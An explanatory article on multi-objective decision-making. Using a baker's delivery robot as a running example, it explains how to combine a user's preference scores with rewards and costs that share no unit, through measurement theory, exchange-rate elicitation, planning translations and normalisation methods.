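# Combining a User's Preference Scores with an Agent's Rewards and Costs When They Share No Unit

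## Two sets of numbers with no common unit

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices that have to meet more than one standard. In a common case, an agent, such as a robot or a program, acts for a user and has two sets of numbers to guide its choice. The user supplies one set by giving each course of action a *preference score*, a number for how much they like it. The other set comes from the agent's environment and consists of rewards and costs, such as delivery fees earned and electricity used. The agent has to choose one course of action, and the one the user likes best is often not the one that earns the most.

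The two sets have no common unit. Nobody has said how many euros a point of liking is worth. If an agent adds the numbers anyway, its ranking can change when the user scores out of 100 instead of out of 10.

### States, actions and trajectories

Engineers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) gives the standard definition, in which the process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the immediate numerical feedback. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a delivery robot, a state might record the robot's position, its battery charge and the parcels aboard, and an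 action might be driving one block or handing over a parcel. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through from start to finish. Write C(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s. The *net return* of a trajectory τ is then the rewards collected along it minus the costs of its actions:

G(τ) = Σₜ [R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(sₜ, aₜ)]

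Many texts also multiply each later reward by a further factor between 0 and 1 so that distant rewards count for less, but this is unnecessary for a single short delivery round. Subtracting cost from reward, as the formula does, makes sense only if the two share a unit. For the robot they do, since fees and electricity are both measured in money.

This basic model doesn't include the preference score. A user may attach one to an action, an outcome or a whole trajectory, and the designer then has to track it alongside the reward. Multi-objective versions of the model can include it because they replace the single reward with a vector that has one entry for each objective. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an order of trajectories for each human value, based on how well they fit that value, and then uses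 numbers to represent the order.

### A delivery robot with four rounds

Suppose a baker owns a delivery robot that can make its morning round in four ways, or trajectories. The baker scores each trajectory out of 10, and its net return is in the environment's units, say euros. The pairs (preference score, net return) are A (9, 20), B (6, 55), C (2, 70) and D (5, 40). A is the slow, courteous round the baker likes best. C earns the most but annoys the neighbours.

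We can compare B with D without a common unit because B has both a higher preference score and a higher net return. B therefore *dominates* D, meaning that it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. No option dominates A, B or C, and these three make up the *Pareto front*. Moving from B to A raises the preference score by three points and lowers net return by 35. Moving from B to C lowers the score by four points and raises net return by 15. Dominance doesn't determine whether either move is worthwhile.

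Adding the two numbers does give an answer:

| Trajectory | Score out of 10 | Net return | Sum, score out of 10 | Sum, score out of 100 | Sum, score out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 20 | 29 | 110 | **920** |
| B | 6 | 55 | 61 | **115** | 655 |
| C | 2 | 70 | **72** | 90 | 270 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 45 | 90 | 540 |

With scores out of 10, C has the highest sum. If the baker restates the same preferences out of 100, so that a 6 becomes a 60, B has the highest sum, and out of 1,000, A does. Changing the unit of the net return can also change the result. With scores still out of 1,000 but the net return in cents, C is highest again with 7,200, against 6,100 for B and 2,900 for A. Only D can never win, because B beats it on both scales whatever the units.

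Weighting the score does not remove the problem, since a weight that suits scores out of 10 is ten times too heavy for scores out of 100. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right and weights each theory's ratings of actions by its credence in that theory. If one theory's ratings are in "utils" and the other's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets undue weight because its numbers are larger.

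The effect also shows up in agents that learn by trial and error. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which an agent on a grid gathers gold, gems and swords, each with its own reward. When the rewards were rescaled, an agent that maximised their sum gathered a different mix of resources. An agent that maximised Nash welfare, which in effect multiplies the rewards instead of adding them, kept roughly the same mix. The sensitivity therefore comes from adding the rewards, but this doesn't establish that a baker's scores should be multiplied.

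### What a scale allows

The theory behind this comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether sensations can be measured, and failed to agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by which transformations of the numbers preserve the information they record.

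On an *ordinal scale*, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only the order of the numbers carries meaning, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an *interval scale*, ratios of differences also carry meaning, so the only allowed change is to replace x by ax + b, where a > 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, as is converting a date from one calendar to another. The zero on an interval scale is a convention, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio scale*, such as length or weight, has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet. An object that is twice as long as another is therefore twice as long in any unit.

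*Basic Measurement Theory*, by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, defines a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every rescaling that its scales allow. For example, the claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's is true if the two temperatures are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, so the ratio is 1.15 and the claim is false. A claim about the ratio of two temperature *differences* has the same truth value on both scales.

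The same test applies to the baker's scores. "A scores higher than B" stays true under any change that keeps the order. "The gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B" (four points against three) holds on an interval scale. But squaring the scores, which keeps their order, turns the gaps into 32 and 45 and makes the claim false. "The baker likes A four and a half times as much as C" needs a ratio scale. "B has a higher total than A" is true when the baker scores out of 100 and false when the baker scores out of 1,000, so it fails the test even if both scales are ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes give the textbook example of adding a person's weight and height. The unit of each quantity can change independently of the other, so no statement about the sum passes the test.

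What does the damage is the free choice of unit. Adding a constant to all four of the baker's scores raises every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. Suppes and Zinnes accordingly accept the sum of two quantities when each is fixed up to an added constant, and they reject the rule of thumb that nobody may add numbers from an interval scale, since one can perfectly well say that January was warmer on average than February. A sum of score and return would pass if something tied the two units together. (Impossibility theorems show how little remains when nothing does.)

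Net return has a natural zero, the point at which the round pays for itself, and converting euros to cents only multiplies it, so it is reasonable to treat it as a ratio scale. The scale type of the preference scores is much less clear. Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, reports as well established in decision analysis that people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. If the baker's scores are only ordinal, squaring them is as permissible as changing their unit, and the sums become 101 for A, 91 for B, 74 for C and 65 for D, so A wins. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them was strictly improper, but that it often led to fruitful results and outlawing it would do no good. That tolerance makes sense for a researcher who can check an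 average against further data, but a robot that acts on the sum has no such check beforehand.

### Incommensurable scales and incomparable options

Two scales are *incommensurable* when no given rate converts units of one into units of the other. Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Writers often conflate the two ideas, and their terminology varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for options that are incomparable in this sense. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves the word for values that lack a common unit of measurement, an idea Chang traces to Aristotle. Chang's usage is the one that suits an agent with two scales.

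Chang's main point is that options can be comparable without a common unit. A person can rank things first, second and third without a unit for the distance between them. For example, B ranks above D because it is better at any exchange rate. Options may also be comparable when neither dominates the other. The baker may prefer B to A after a moment's thought, without being able to say what a point of liking is worth.

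A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies the distinction to training language models on human judgements. It argues that a helpfulness score of 3 and a harmfulness score of 2 are meaningless when combined, but that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is plainly better for humanity than explaining it. The post recommends asking people for the overall comparison and never combining the two scores. One reply points out that nobody has direct access to "beneficial for humanity". Someone still has to make the overall judgement, and an agent that has only the two scores cannot do so.

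People disagree about how often such judgements fail. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person who compares two trajectories give any of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Common practice discards the last answer as noise, but they treat it as information about a conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. Their model is based on an idealised picture in which a clear preference arises only when one trajectory dominates the other. This would make the baker's A, B and C incomparable with one another, which seems too strong for someone who can prefer B on reflection. The picture fits better when a person cannot decide even on reflection, which does happen.

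Some also argue that a common unit must exist, because the agent does choose in the end and its choice implies an exchange rate. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, answers that this is circular. A utility function is meant to explain and predict choices, and one inferred from a choice explains nothing unless it also predicts the next. Edmonds's example is chess, where a player weighs pieces, pawn positions, control of the centre and time on the clock, and trades them off differently in each position and against each opponent. If the baker picks B over A today, then three points are worth less than 35 euros to the baker today. It would take more observations to learn whether that holds on a rainy day or in the week before Christmas. Edmonds allows that a single utility may work in restricted domains, and a morning bread round could well be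 one.

### Where the problem turns up

Automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions, has split over whether the value of goals can be compared with the cost of actions. *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions* (Katz, Keyder and colleagues, 2019) describes both approaches. Net-benefit planning treats value and cost as comparable and maximises value minus cost, while oversubscription planning treats them as not comparable and maximises value within a budget.

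An example in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search* (Domshlak and Mirkis, 2015) shows how assuming a common unit can change the plan. A truck starts at A and can drive to B, where two packages wait, and on to C. Every drive, loading and unloading costs one unit, and every package that reaches C earns one unit of value. Delivering one package takes four actions and delivering both takes six. Subtracting cost from value gives −3 for one package and −4 for two, so a net-benefit planner leaves the truck at A. An oversubscription planner with a budget of four delivers one package. If each package earns ten units instead, the net-benefit planner delivers both, for a total of 14, while the oversubscription planner still delivers one.

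Heating controllers trade energy against comfort every quarter of an hour, usually by means of a weighted sum. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) comes close to the baker's case, because its discomfort cost depends on the occupants' feedback. The controller minimises β × discomfort + (1 − β) × energy cost. Without a common unit, a β of one half is no more neutral than any other value. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, the ratio of the weights determines where on the trade-off the building runs, and such weightings transfer poorly from one setting to another.

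Designers mostly choose the weights by trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. The paper's own simulations of a heat pump in a Brussels house suggest that this deserves more care. At the largest weight tried for the weighted sum, three control algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing the weighted discomfort penalty with a hard limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

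An assistant that spends a user's money has to weigh how well a product fits the user's taste against its price. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, add that even an excellent fit does not settle whether the agent may buy, which also depends on factors such as the return policy and how well the product information answers the user's worries. They cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. An assistant may also have to weigh preferences against the user's time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives assistants a budget for interruptions. Its shopping agent earns reward for meeting preferences that the shopper may never have stated, but asking about them uses up the shopper's attention.

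### Six responses

Researchers and designers have answered the problem in six main ways.

- Estimate an exchange rate, the amount of net return that makes up for the loss of one point of preference score, and then add, as *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (2026) does when it charges 5 euros for each hour spent one degree outside the comfort range, beyond a yearly allowance.
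- Normalise both scales by their range, their spread or some other reference before combining them, as *EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for household energy management, does with energy cost before adding a discomfort term.
- Put one scale first and use the other only to break ties, or set a limit on one and maximise the other, as the oversubscription planner does with its budget.
- Compare the options two at a time on each scale and build a ranking from the results, which is how *ValuePilot* (2025) orders an agent's possible actions under a user's values.
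- Leave the options on the Pareto front unranked and let the user choose among them.
- Treat the user's numbers as guidance about what the reward should have been in the first place, so that there is no second quantity to add.

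## Estimating an exchange rate and adding

If the baker can supply an exchange rate, the robot can simply add. Write r for the rate, in euros per point. The total for a trajectory is then

total = r × preference score + net return

and it comes out in euros. A change of units no longer affects the ranking, because r changes too. If the baker scores out of 100 instead of out of 10, each point is worth a tenth as much and every total stays the same.

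### Why ask for a rate

People who favour this approach argue that anyone who chooses consistently already behaves as if there were an exchange rate. Suppose the baker can compare any two rounds, has no circular preferences, and always prefers more money to less. Round B scores 6 and earns 55 euros. If a round that scores 9 would have to earn 35 euros for the baker to find it exactly as good as B, the baker is trading three points for 20 euros, and A, which scores 9 but earns only 20 euros, is worse than B. Such an amount exists for any other pair of scores too, unless no amount of money could make up for the difference in scores.

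Even if a designer states no rate, the robot's choices imply one. A robot that always runs B acts as if the four points between C and B were worth at least 15 euros and the three points between B and A at most 35. A cost budget similarly implies a rate. The baker might reject the implied rate on seeing it, so it seems better to ask first. Edmonds's objection that a utility inferred from a choice explains nothing applies less here, because a rate the baker states on Monday gives a testable prediction of what the baker will choose on Tuesday.

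However, the argument only establishes a rate for each trade, and the rates may differ. The baker might pay 60 euros to get from a rude round that scores 2 to a decent one that scores 5, but only 20 to get from 6 to 9. Adding with a single r assumes that a point is worth the same at every level of score and return. Decision analysts have worked out weaker assumptions that still allow adding.

### The additive value model

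Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe the additive value function as the standard model for options with several attributes, which for the baker are score and net return. It has the form

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Each vᵢ converts the level of one attribute into a value from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The formula with a single r is the special case with two attributes and both vᵢ linear. If the vᵢ are curved, the exchange rate varies along the scales, but the weighted values can still be added.

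The main condition for such a function is *mutual preferential independence*, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. It requires that preferences among levels of some attributes not depend on where the remaining attributes are fixed. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, gives the example of a meal with two attributes, main course and wine. Someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates the condition. With three or more attributes, and some technical assumptions about how finely the scales divide, preferential independence is enough for an additive function to exist.

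With only two attributes it isn't enough, because it then requires only that a higher score is better whatever the return, and that more return is better whatever the score. Almost any baker would accept that. Bouyssou and Pirlot add the *Thomsen condition*, which requires separate trades to be consistent with each other. Suppose the baker finds a round that scores 4 and earns 50 euros exactly as good as one that scores 6 and earns 40, and one that scores 6 and earns 60 exactly as good as one that scores 8 and earns 50. Two points are worth 10 euros in both cases. The baker must then be indifferent between scoring 4 and earning 60 and scoring 8 and earning 40, so four points must be worth 20 euros. If the baker would give up only 15 euros for the four points, no choice of weights and curves will produce an additive value function that fits these preferences.

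Even if an additive function exists, the baker's scores may be the wrong numbers to put into it. Smith and Dyer point out that people usually rate one attribute without thinking about the others. Adding such ratings assumes *difference independence*, meaning that an improvement from 2 to 6 counts the same no matter how much the round earns.

Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of its length and by a term for consumption. Asked which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, but an additive model needs the halfway point on a logarithmic scale, about 0.45, because a product becomes a sum only after taking logarithms. An analyst who builds an additive model on the answer 0.6 can rank options wrongly, even though this person's preferences meet Keeney and Raiffa's condition. In the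 baker's case, one would check whether a courteous round is worth more on days when the takings are good.

### Questions that reveal the rate

The most direct way to estimate an exchange rate is to ask for a price. Smith and Dyer describe a doctor comparing job offers. If a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles is as good to her as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with equal prestige and after adjusting for living costs, then being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year to her. Analysts usually assume that this price doesn't depend on her salary, but it does if she would pay more for the location once she earned more.

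A series of such questions can settle a choice without any formula. In an example Bouyssou and Pirlot take from the decision-analysis literature, a consultant is choosing among five offices that differ in commute, closeness to clients, services, size and rent. Two offices drop out early because another is better on nearly everything. The consultant then answers four questions, such as how much more monthly rent they would accept for an office with telephone and fax than for one with no facilities (about $250). Each answer lets the consultant replace a real office with an imaginary one that is equally good but matches its rivals on one more attribute. After the fourth swap, one office dominates. However, the consultant has to start the questions again if a new office comes on the market.

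An analyst can build a reusable scale with a *standard sequence*. The analyst starts at a score of 2 and asks the baker what score would make up for losing 10 euros of return. Suppose the baker answers 4, then gives 6 when asked the same question from 4, and 9 when asked from 6. Each step is worth 10 euros, even though the last covers three points and the others cover two. Counting from a score of 2, B's score is worth 20 euros and A's is worth 30, so the totals are 75 for B, 70 for C and 50 for A. However, Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that judgements of exact indifference are less firm than preferences, that most of the options in the questions are imaginary, and that an early error carries over into later steps.

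Many analysts ask for weights instead. A weight means something only for a given range, so Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, recommend *swing weights*, which compare the move from worst to best on one attribute with the move from worst to best on another. They object to asking which attribute matters more, because nobody has a mathematical definition of importance in this sense.

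The baker's rounds run from 2 to 9 points and from 20 to 70 euros. If the baker values the 7-point swing as much as the 50-euro swing, the rate is 50/7, or about 7.14 euros per point, and B is best. If the score swing is worth half as much as the money swing, the rate is 3.57 and C is best. If it is worth twice as much, the rate is 14.29 and A is best. If the scores had run from 0 to 10, equal weights would have meant a rate of 5, so the weights have to change when the range does. People tend to adjust them too little. Parnell and Trainor found that their students said they understood swing weights and then went back to weighting by importance.

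Their remedy is a matrix in which a group sorts every attribute by importance and by range before assigning weights. Analysts used it for the US Army's 2005 review of base closures, in which the law required them to evaluate about 100 installations with the same model. Three experienced analysts needed several hours to develop the matrix.

### How precise the rate has to be

For the baker, a rough answer may be enough. C beats B if 15 euros are worth more than four points, so the rate must be below 3.75 euros per point. B beats A if 35 euros are worth more than three points, so the rate must be below about 11.67.

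| Euros per point | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 67 | **74** | 50 |
| 5 | 65 | **85** | 80 | 65 |
| 10 | 110 | **115** | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | **155** | 145 | 100 | 115 |

So a baker who puts the rate somewhere between 4 and 10 euros has told the robot to run B.

The baker doesn't have to name a rate. Preferring B to both A and C implies a rate between 3.75 and 11.67. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a general version in which every stated preference becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming can then be used to check whether any additive model satisfies all of them. If several do, the analyst can explore the whole set.

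Estimating the rate is unnecessary with four rounds, since the comparisons have already picked the winner. It is useful when there are hundreds of rounds, or when a new one appears. Suppose a new round scores 7 and earns 45. It beats B at any rate above 10 and beats A at any rate below 12.5. The robot needs to ask one more question if it has only narrowed the rate to between 3.75 and 11.67, but not if the baker has said "between 4 and 10".

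Groups don't always need to agree exactly on the weights either. Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which each person spreads 100 points over the attributes, the people with the most unusual weights explain their reasons, and the group votes again before averaging the weights. If some disagreement remains, the analysts check whether it would change the choice. In Parnell and Trainor's experience, it often doesn't.

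### Planning with priced goals

Once the rate is known, an agent still has to find the trajectory with the highest total, and there may be far too many to list. Net-benefit planning is the version of this problem that planning researchers have studied most closely. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, distinguish hard goals, which a plan has to achieve, from soft goals, which it may skip. Each soft goal p has a utility u(p), and the utility of a plan π with cost c(π) is

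u(π) = (sum of u(p) over the soft goals that π achieves) − c(π)

Keyder and Geffner proved that an ordinary planner, which only minimises cost, can solve problems with soft goals after a simple translation. These problems seem to require a planner both to choose which soft goals to pursue and to find a low-cost way to achieve them. Researchers had already developed special algorithms for them, and the International Planning Competition had added a track for them.

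For every soft goal p, the translation adds a hard goal that the planner can meet in two ways. The action *collect* has zero cost but is possible only if p is true. The action *forgo* has cost u(p) and is possible only if p is false. Both become available only after an *end* action that closes the real plan, so the planner cannot use them and then resume that plan. The cost of a translated plan is therefore c(π) plus the utility of every soft goal it misses, which equals the total utility of all soft goals minus u(π). That total is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost translated plan is also the plan with the highest utility.

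In Domshlak and Mirkis's truck example, if each package is worth 10, staying put costs 20 because neither package is delivered. Delivering one package costs 14, which is 4 for the actions and 10 for the package left behind. Delivering both costs 6, so the planner chooses that. If each package is worth 1, the three costs are 2, 5 and 6, and the truck stays where it is.

Keyder and Geffner tried the translation on the 180 problems of the 2008 competition's track for optimal net-benefit planners. A cost-minimising version of the planner HSP solved 78 of the translated problems, while the winner of that track had solved 71 of the originals. The net-benefit version of HSP had solved only 49, partly because it planned separately for roughly every subset of the soft goals. Translating doesn't always help, since another planner, Mips-XXL, solved 55 of the original problems but only 50 of the translated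 ones.

The gap was larger among planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best. On 110 problems, the cost-based planner LAMA found the best plan or tied for it in 98 cases according to the paper's text (97 in its table), compared with 34 for the best planner built for soft goals. An earlier test by another team had favoured a planner built for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to an uninformative search heuristic and to a translation that did not fix the order of the *collect* and *forgo* actions.

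The translation assumes that the utilities are given in the same unit as the costs. For the baker, the exchange rate would become the cost of forgoing one point, and someone would still have to supply that rate.

The agent can also ask the user questions while it works. In Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick's *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, questions are actions with costs. A robot tour guide, for example, can ask whether a visitor likes the outdoors before it picks the next sight. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer can improve the plan by more than the question's cost. Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to rates of 5 and 13 euros. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is B, with an average total of 109. If it asks, it chooses B at the low rate, for a total of 85, and A at the high rate, for a total of 137, which averages 111. The answer is worth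 2 euros, so the robot shouldn't ask if the baker's annoyance at the question would outweigh that.

### Recovering the weights from comparisons

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that users can't state their weights and can only say which of two policies they prefer. The agent knows the Markov decision process, whose reward is a vector with k objectives. A policy's value to the user is the weighted sum ⟨w*, V⟩, where w* is the user's hidden vector of non-negative weights and V is the vector of expected totals the policy achieves on the objectives. The user names the better of two policies if their values differ by more than a small ε, and otherwise says they are indistinguishable.

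Shao and colleagues also allow queries that represent each policy by at most k + 1 trajectories, each with a probability, which together match the policy's expected total on every objective. This is easier to read than a full list of the policy's states and actions, and a single trajectory could not distinguish a policy that is good or bad at random from one that is always mediocre. For example, a commuter might compare a road route that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour.

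To measure how much better one policy is than another, the algorithm mixes policies with doing nothing. For the baker, it would start with the best round on each scale alone, A for score and C for return, and ask which is better. If the baker says C, the algorithm would then compare A with a lottery in which the robot runs C with some probability and otherwise stays at home, adjusting the probability until the baker has no preference between them. If that happens at 0.8125, then 0.8125 × (2r + 70) = 9r + 20, which gives r = 5. With more objectives, the algorithm repeats this for more policies and solves a system of linear equations.

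The number of comparisons grows in proportion to k log(k/ε). For a fixed number of objectives, the resulting policy falls short of the user's best one by at most a constant times the cube root of ε. If the user can tell apart differences a thousand times smaller, this bound therefore shrinks only tenfold. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible. In the basic version, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. A variant avoids this but needs a parameter set in advance.

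These guarantees hold for a user who has fixed linear weights and for whom doing nothing is worth zero on every objective. The second condition treats the preference score as a ratio scale with its zero at staying home. A baker whose customers would go without bread might put staying home at −10. With a true rate of 5, the baker would then be indifferent at a probability of about 0.885, and the equation above would estimate the rate at 5.80. The robot would still run B, but in a case closer to a boundary, this error could lead it to choose wrongly.

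### When goals reduce to one reward

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, has a general version of the case for one total. The *reward hypothesis*, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start from a person's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries among histories. A single reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

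- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
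- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility and guarantee a utility u for whole histories. The fifth splits that utility into a reward for each step, so that u(t·h) = R(t) + γ(t)u(h) for a step t followed by a history h.

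The continuity axiom lets us get amounts from a ranking. At 5 euros per point, B is worth 85 euros, C 80 and A 65, so a lottery with a three-quarters chance of B and a one-quarter chance of A is exactly as good as C. From that probability, we can infer that C's value is three-quarters of the way from A's to B's.

The theorem does not establish that the reward is a weighted sum of the score and the net return. Suppose courtesy counts double for the baker in December. If the robot can observe the date, these preferences can satisfy all five axioms, but a single r would misrepresent them. A designer who accepts the axioms still has to check whether adding at a fixed rate is justified.

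Anyone who thinks some values are incommensurable has to decide which axiom to give up. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) single out completeness. They argue that writing a goal as a reward function means rejecting both incomparability and incommensurability, and they ask what currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

In Chang's terms, this confuses lacking a common unit with being incomparable. Completeness rules out incomparable options, but it doesn't require a common unit beforehand, because a full ranking of rounds and lotteries determines the trade-offs. Someone who says only that the two scales come without an exchange rate can therefore accept all five axioms, but someone who says that A and C are incomparable has to reject completeness. Treating incomparability as indifference doesn't avoid this, because Bowling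 and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all.

A person may also believe that no amount of money makes up for some loss, in which case they should reject the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, their utility is a list of numbers, and each number matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. This happens if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe option. There is then no exchange rate, but any two options can still be compared.

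Adding can still be useful without completeness, because a range of exchange rates can represent a good deal of indecision. Suppose the baker can say only that a point is worth between 4 and 10 euros, and further thought doesn't narrow this down. B has the highest total throughout that range, so the robot can run it. If the range is 3 to 10 euros instead, C has the highest total at the lower end and B at the upper end. The robot can then rule out A and D, but it can't use the rates to choose between B and C.

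## Normalising both scales before combining them

Even if the baker can't name a range of exchange rates, the robot still has four scores from the baker and four net returns from the environment. Normalisation sets the rate from the spread of these numbers. For example, a designer might treat a difference of seven points as equal to a difference of 50 euros, because each is the full range of its scale, and add the scores and returns at that rate.

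Normalising appeals to designers because the arbitrary choice of unit no longer affects the result. If the baker switches to scores out of 100, the scores and their spread both grow tenfold, so the ranking stays the same. Normalising also requires no questions, so it suits users who are absent or who find questions about trade-offs too hard. When nobody knows how much the user cares about each scale, giving both the same influence can seem the least biased choice, though the meaning of "the same influence" varies between methods.

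### Ranges, standard deviations and ideal points

*Range normalisation* gives the worst value on a scale a 0 and the best a 1:

v = (x − min) / (max − min)

B's score becomes (6 − 2)/7, or 0.57, and its return becomes (55 − 20)/50, or 0.70. With equal weights, B's average is 0.64.

A *z-score* counts how many standard deviations a value lies above the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The baker's scores have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The returns have a mean of 46.25 and a standard deviation of about 18.5. B's score is therefore 0.2 standard deviations above the mean score, and its return is 0.47 standard deviations above the mean return.

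Both methods implicitly set an exchange rate between points and euros. With equal weights, a point is worth 7.14 euros under range normalisation, the same as under equal swing weights, and 18.5/2.5, or about 7.40 euros, under z-scores.

Other methods measure how far each option falls short of an *ideal point*, which combines the best value on every scale. For the baker this is a score of 9 and a return of 70, which no round achieves. *Compromise programming* writes dᵢ for an option's shortfall on scale i, as a fraction of the range, and wᵢ for the weight of that scale. It then picks the option with the smallest

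Lₚ = [Σᵢ (wᵢdᵢ)ᵖ]^(1/p)

If p is 1, this gives the same ranking as a weighted sum of range-normalised values. A larger p puts more emphasis on an option's worst shortfall. As p grows without limit, Lₚ approaches the largest weighted shortfall, which is called the *weighted Chebyshev distance*. B falls short by 3/7 of the range in score and by 3/10 in return, so with weights of one half, its Chebyshev distance is 0.21.

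*TOPSIS*, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, also uses the point that combines the worst values. It divides each value by the square root of the sum of the squares on its scale and then applies the weights. It measures each option's straight-line distance to the ideal point, d⁺, and to the worst point, d⁻, and ranks the options by d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻). Because the divisor depends on the size of the numbers as well as their spread, adding 10 to all the baker's scores can change the ranking. TOPSIS therefore needs scales with a true zero, unlike the other three methods.

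| Method, with equal weights | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range normalisation, average | 0.50 | **0.64** | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| z-scores, average | −0.01 | **0.34** | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| TOPSIS | 0.54 | **0.62** | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Chebyshev distance (lowest is best) | 0.50 | **0.21** | 0.50 | 0.30 |

B ranks first every time, but this is only weak evidence for the methods, because B has the highest total at any rate between 3.75 and 11.67 euros per point. With range normalisation, any weight on the score from about 0.35 to 0.62 gives a rate in that band. A case where the methods disagree would be a better test.

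### An option that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the robot finds another round, H, that scores 3 and earns 58 euros. No other round dominates it, since A, B and D earn less and C scores lower, but no weighted sum ranks it first. At a rate of r euros per point, H beats C only if 3r + 58 is more than 2r + 70, so r must be above 12. It beats B only if 3r + 58 is more than 6r + 55, so r must be below 1. Normalising first doesn't help, because it only changes r.

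On a graph of score against return, H lies below the straight line from B to C, which has a return of 66.25 at a score of 3. Options like this are called *unsupported*, and the Chebyshev distance can select them. With the ranges and ideal point still taken from A to D, and weights of 0.22 on the score and 0.78 on the return, H's weighted shortfalls are 0.189 in score and 0.187 in return. Its distance is the larger of the two, 0.189, compared with 0.22 for C, 0.23 for B, 0.47 for D and 0.78 for A. H stays first for any score weight between about 0.19 and 0.26.

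A weighted sum can also miss trade-offs when robots plan their movements. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must get past two obstacles while keeping its path short and staying away from them. With a weighted sum, the planner finds many paths between the obstacles but only a few around them, however finely the designer tunes the weights. The weighted maximum can reach every path on the Pareto front and needs no more weights than the sum.

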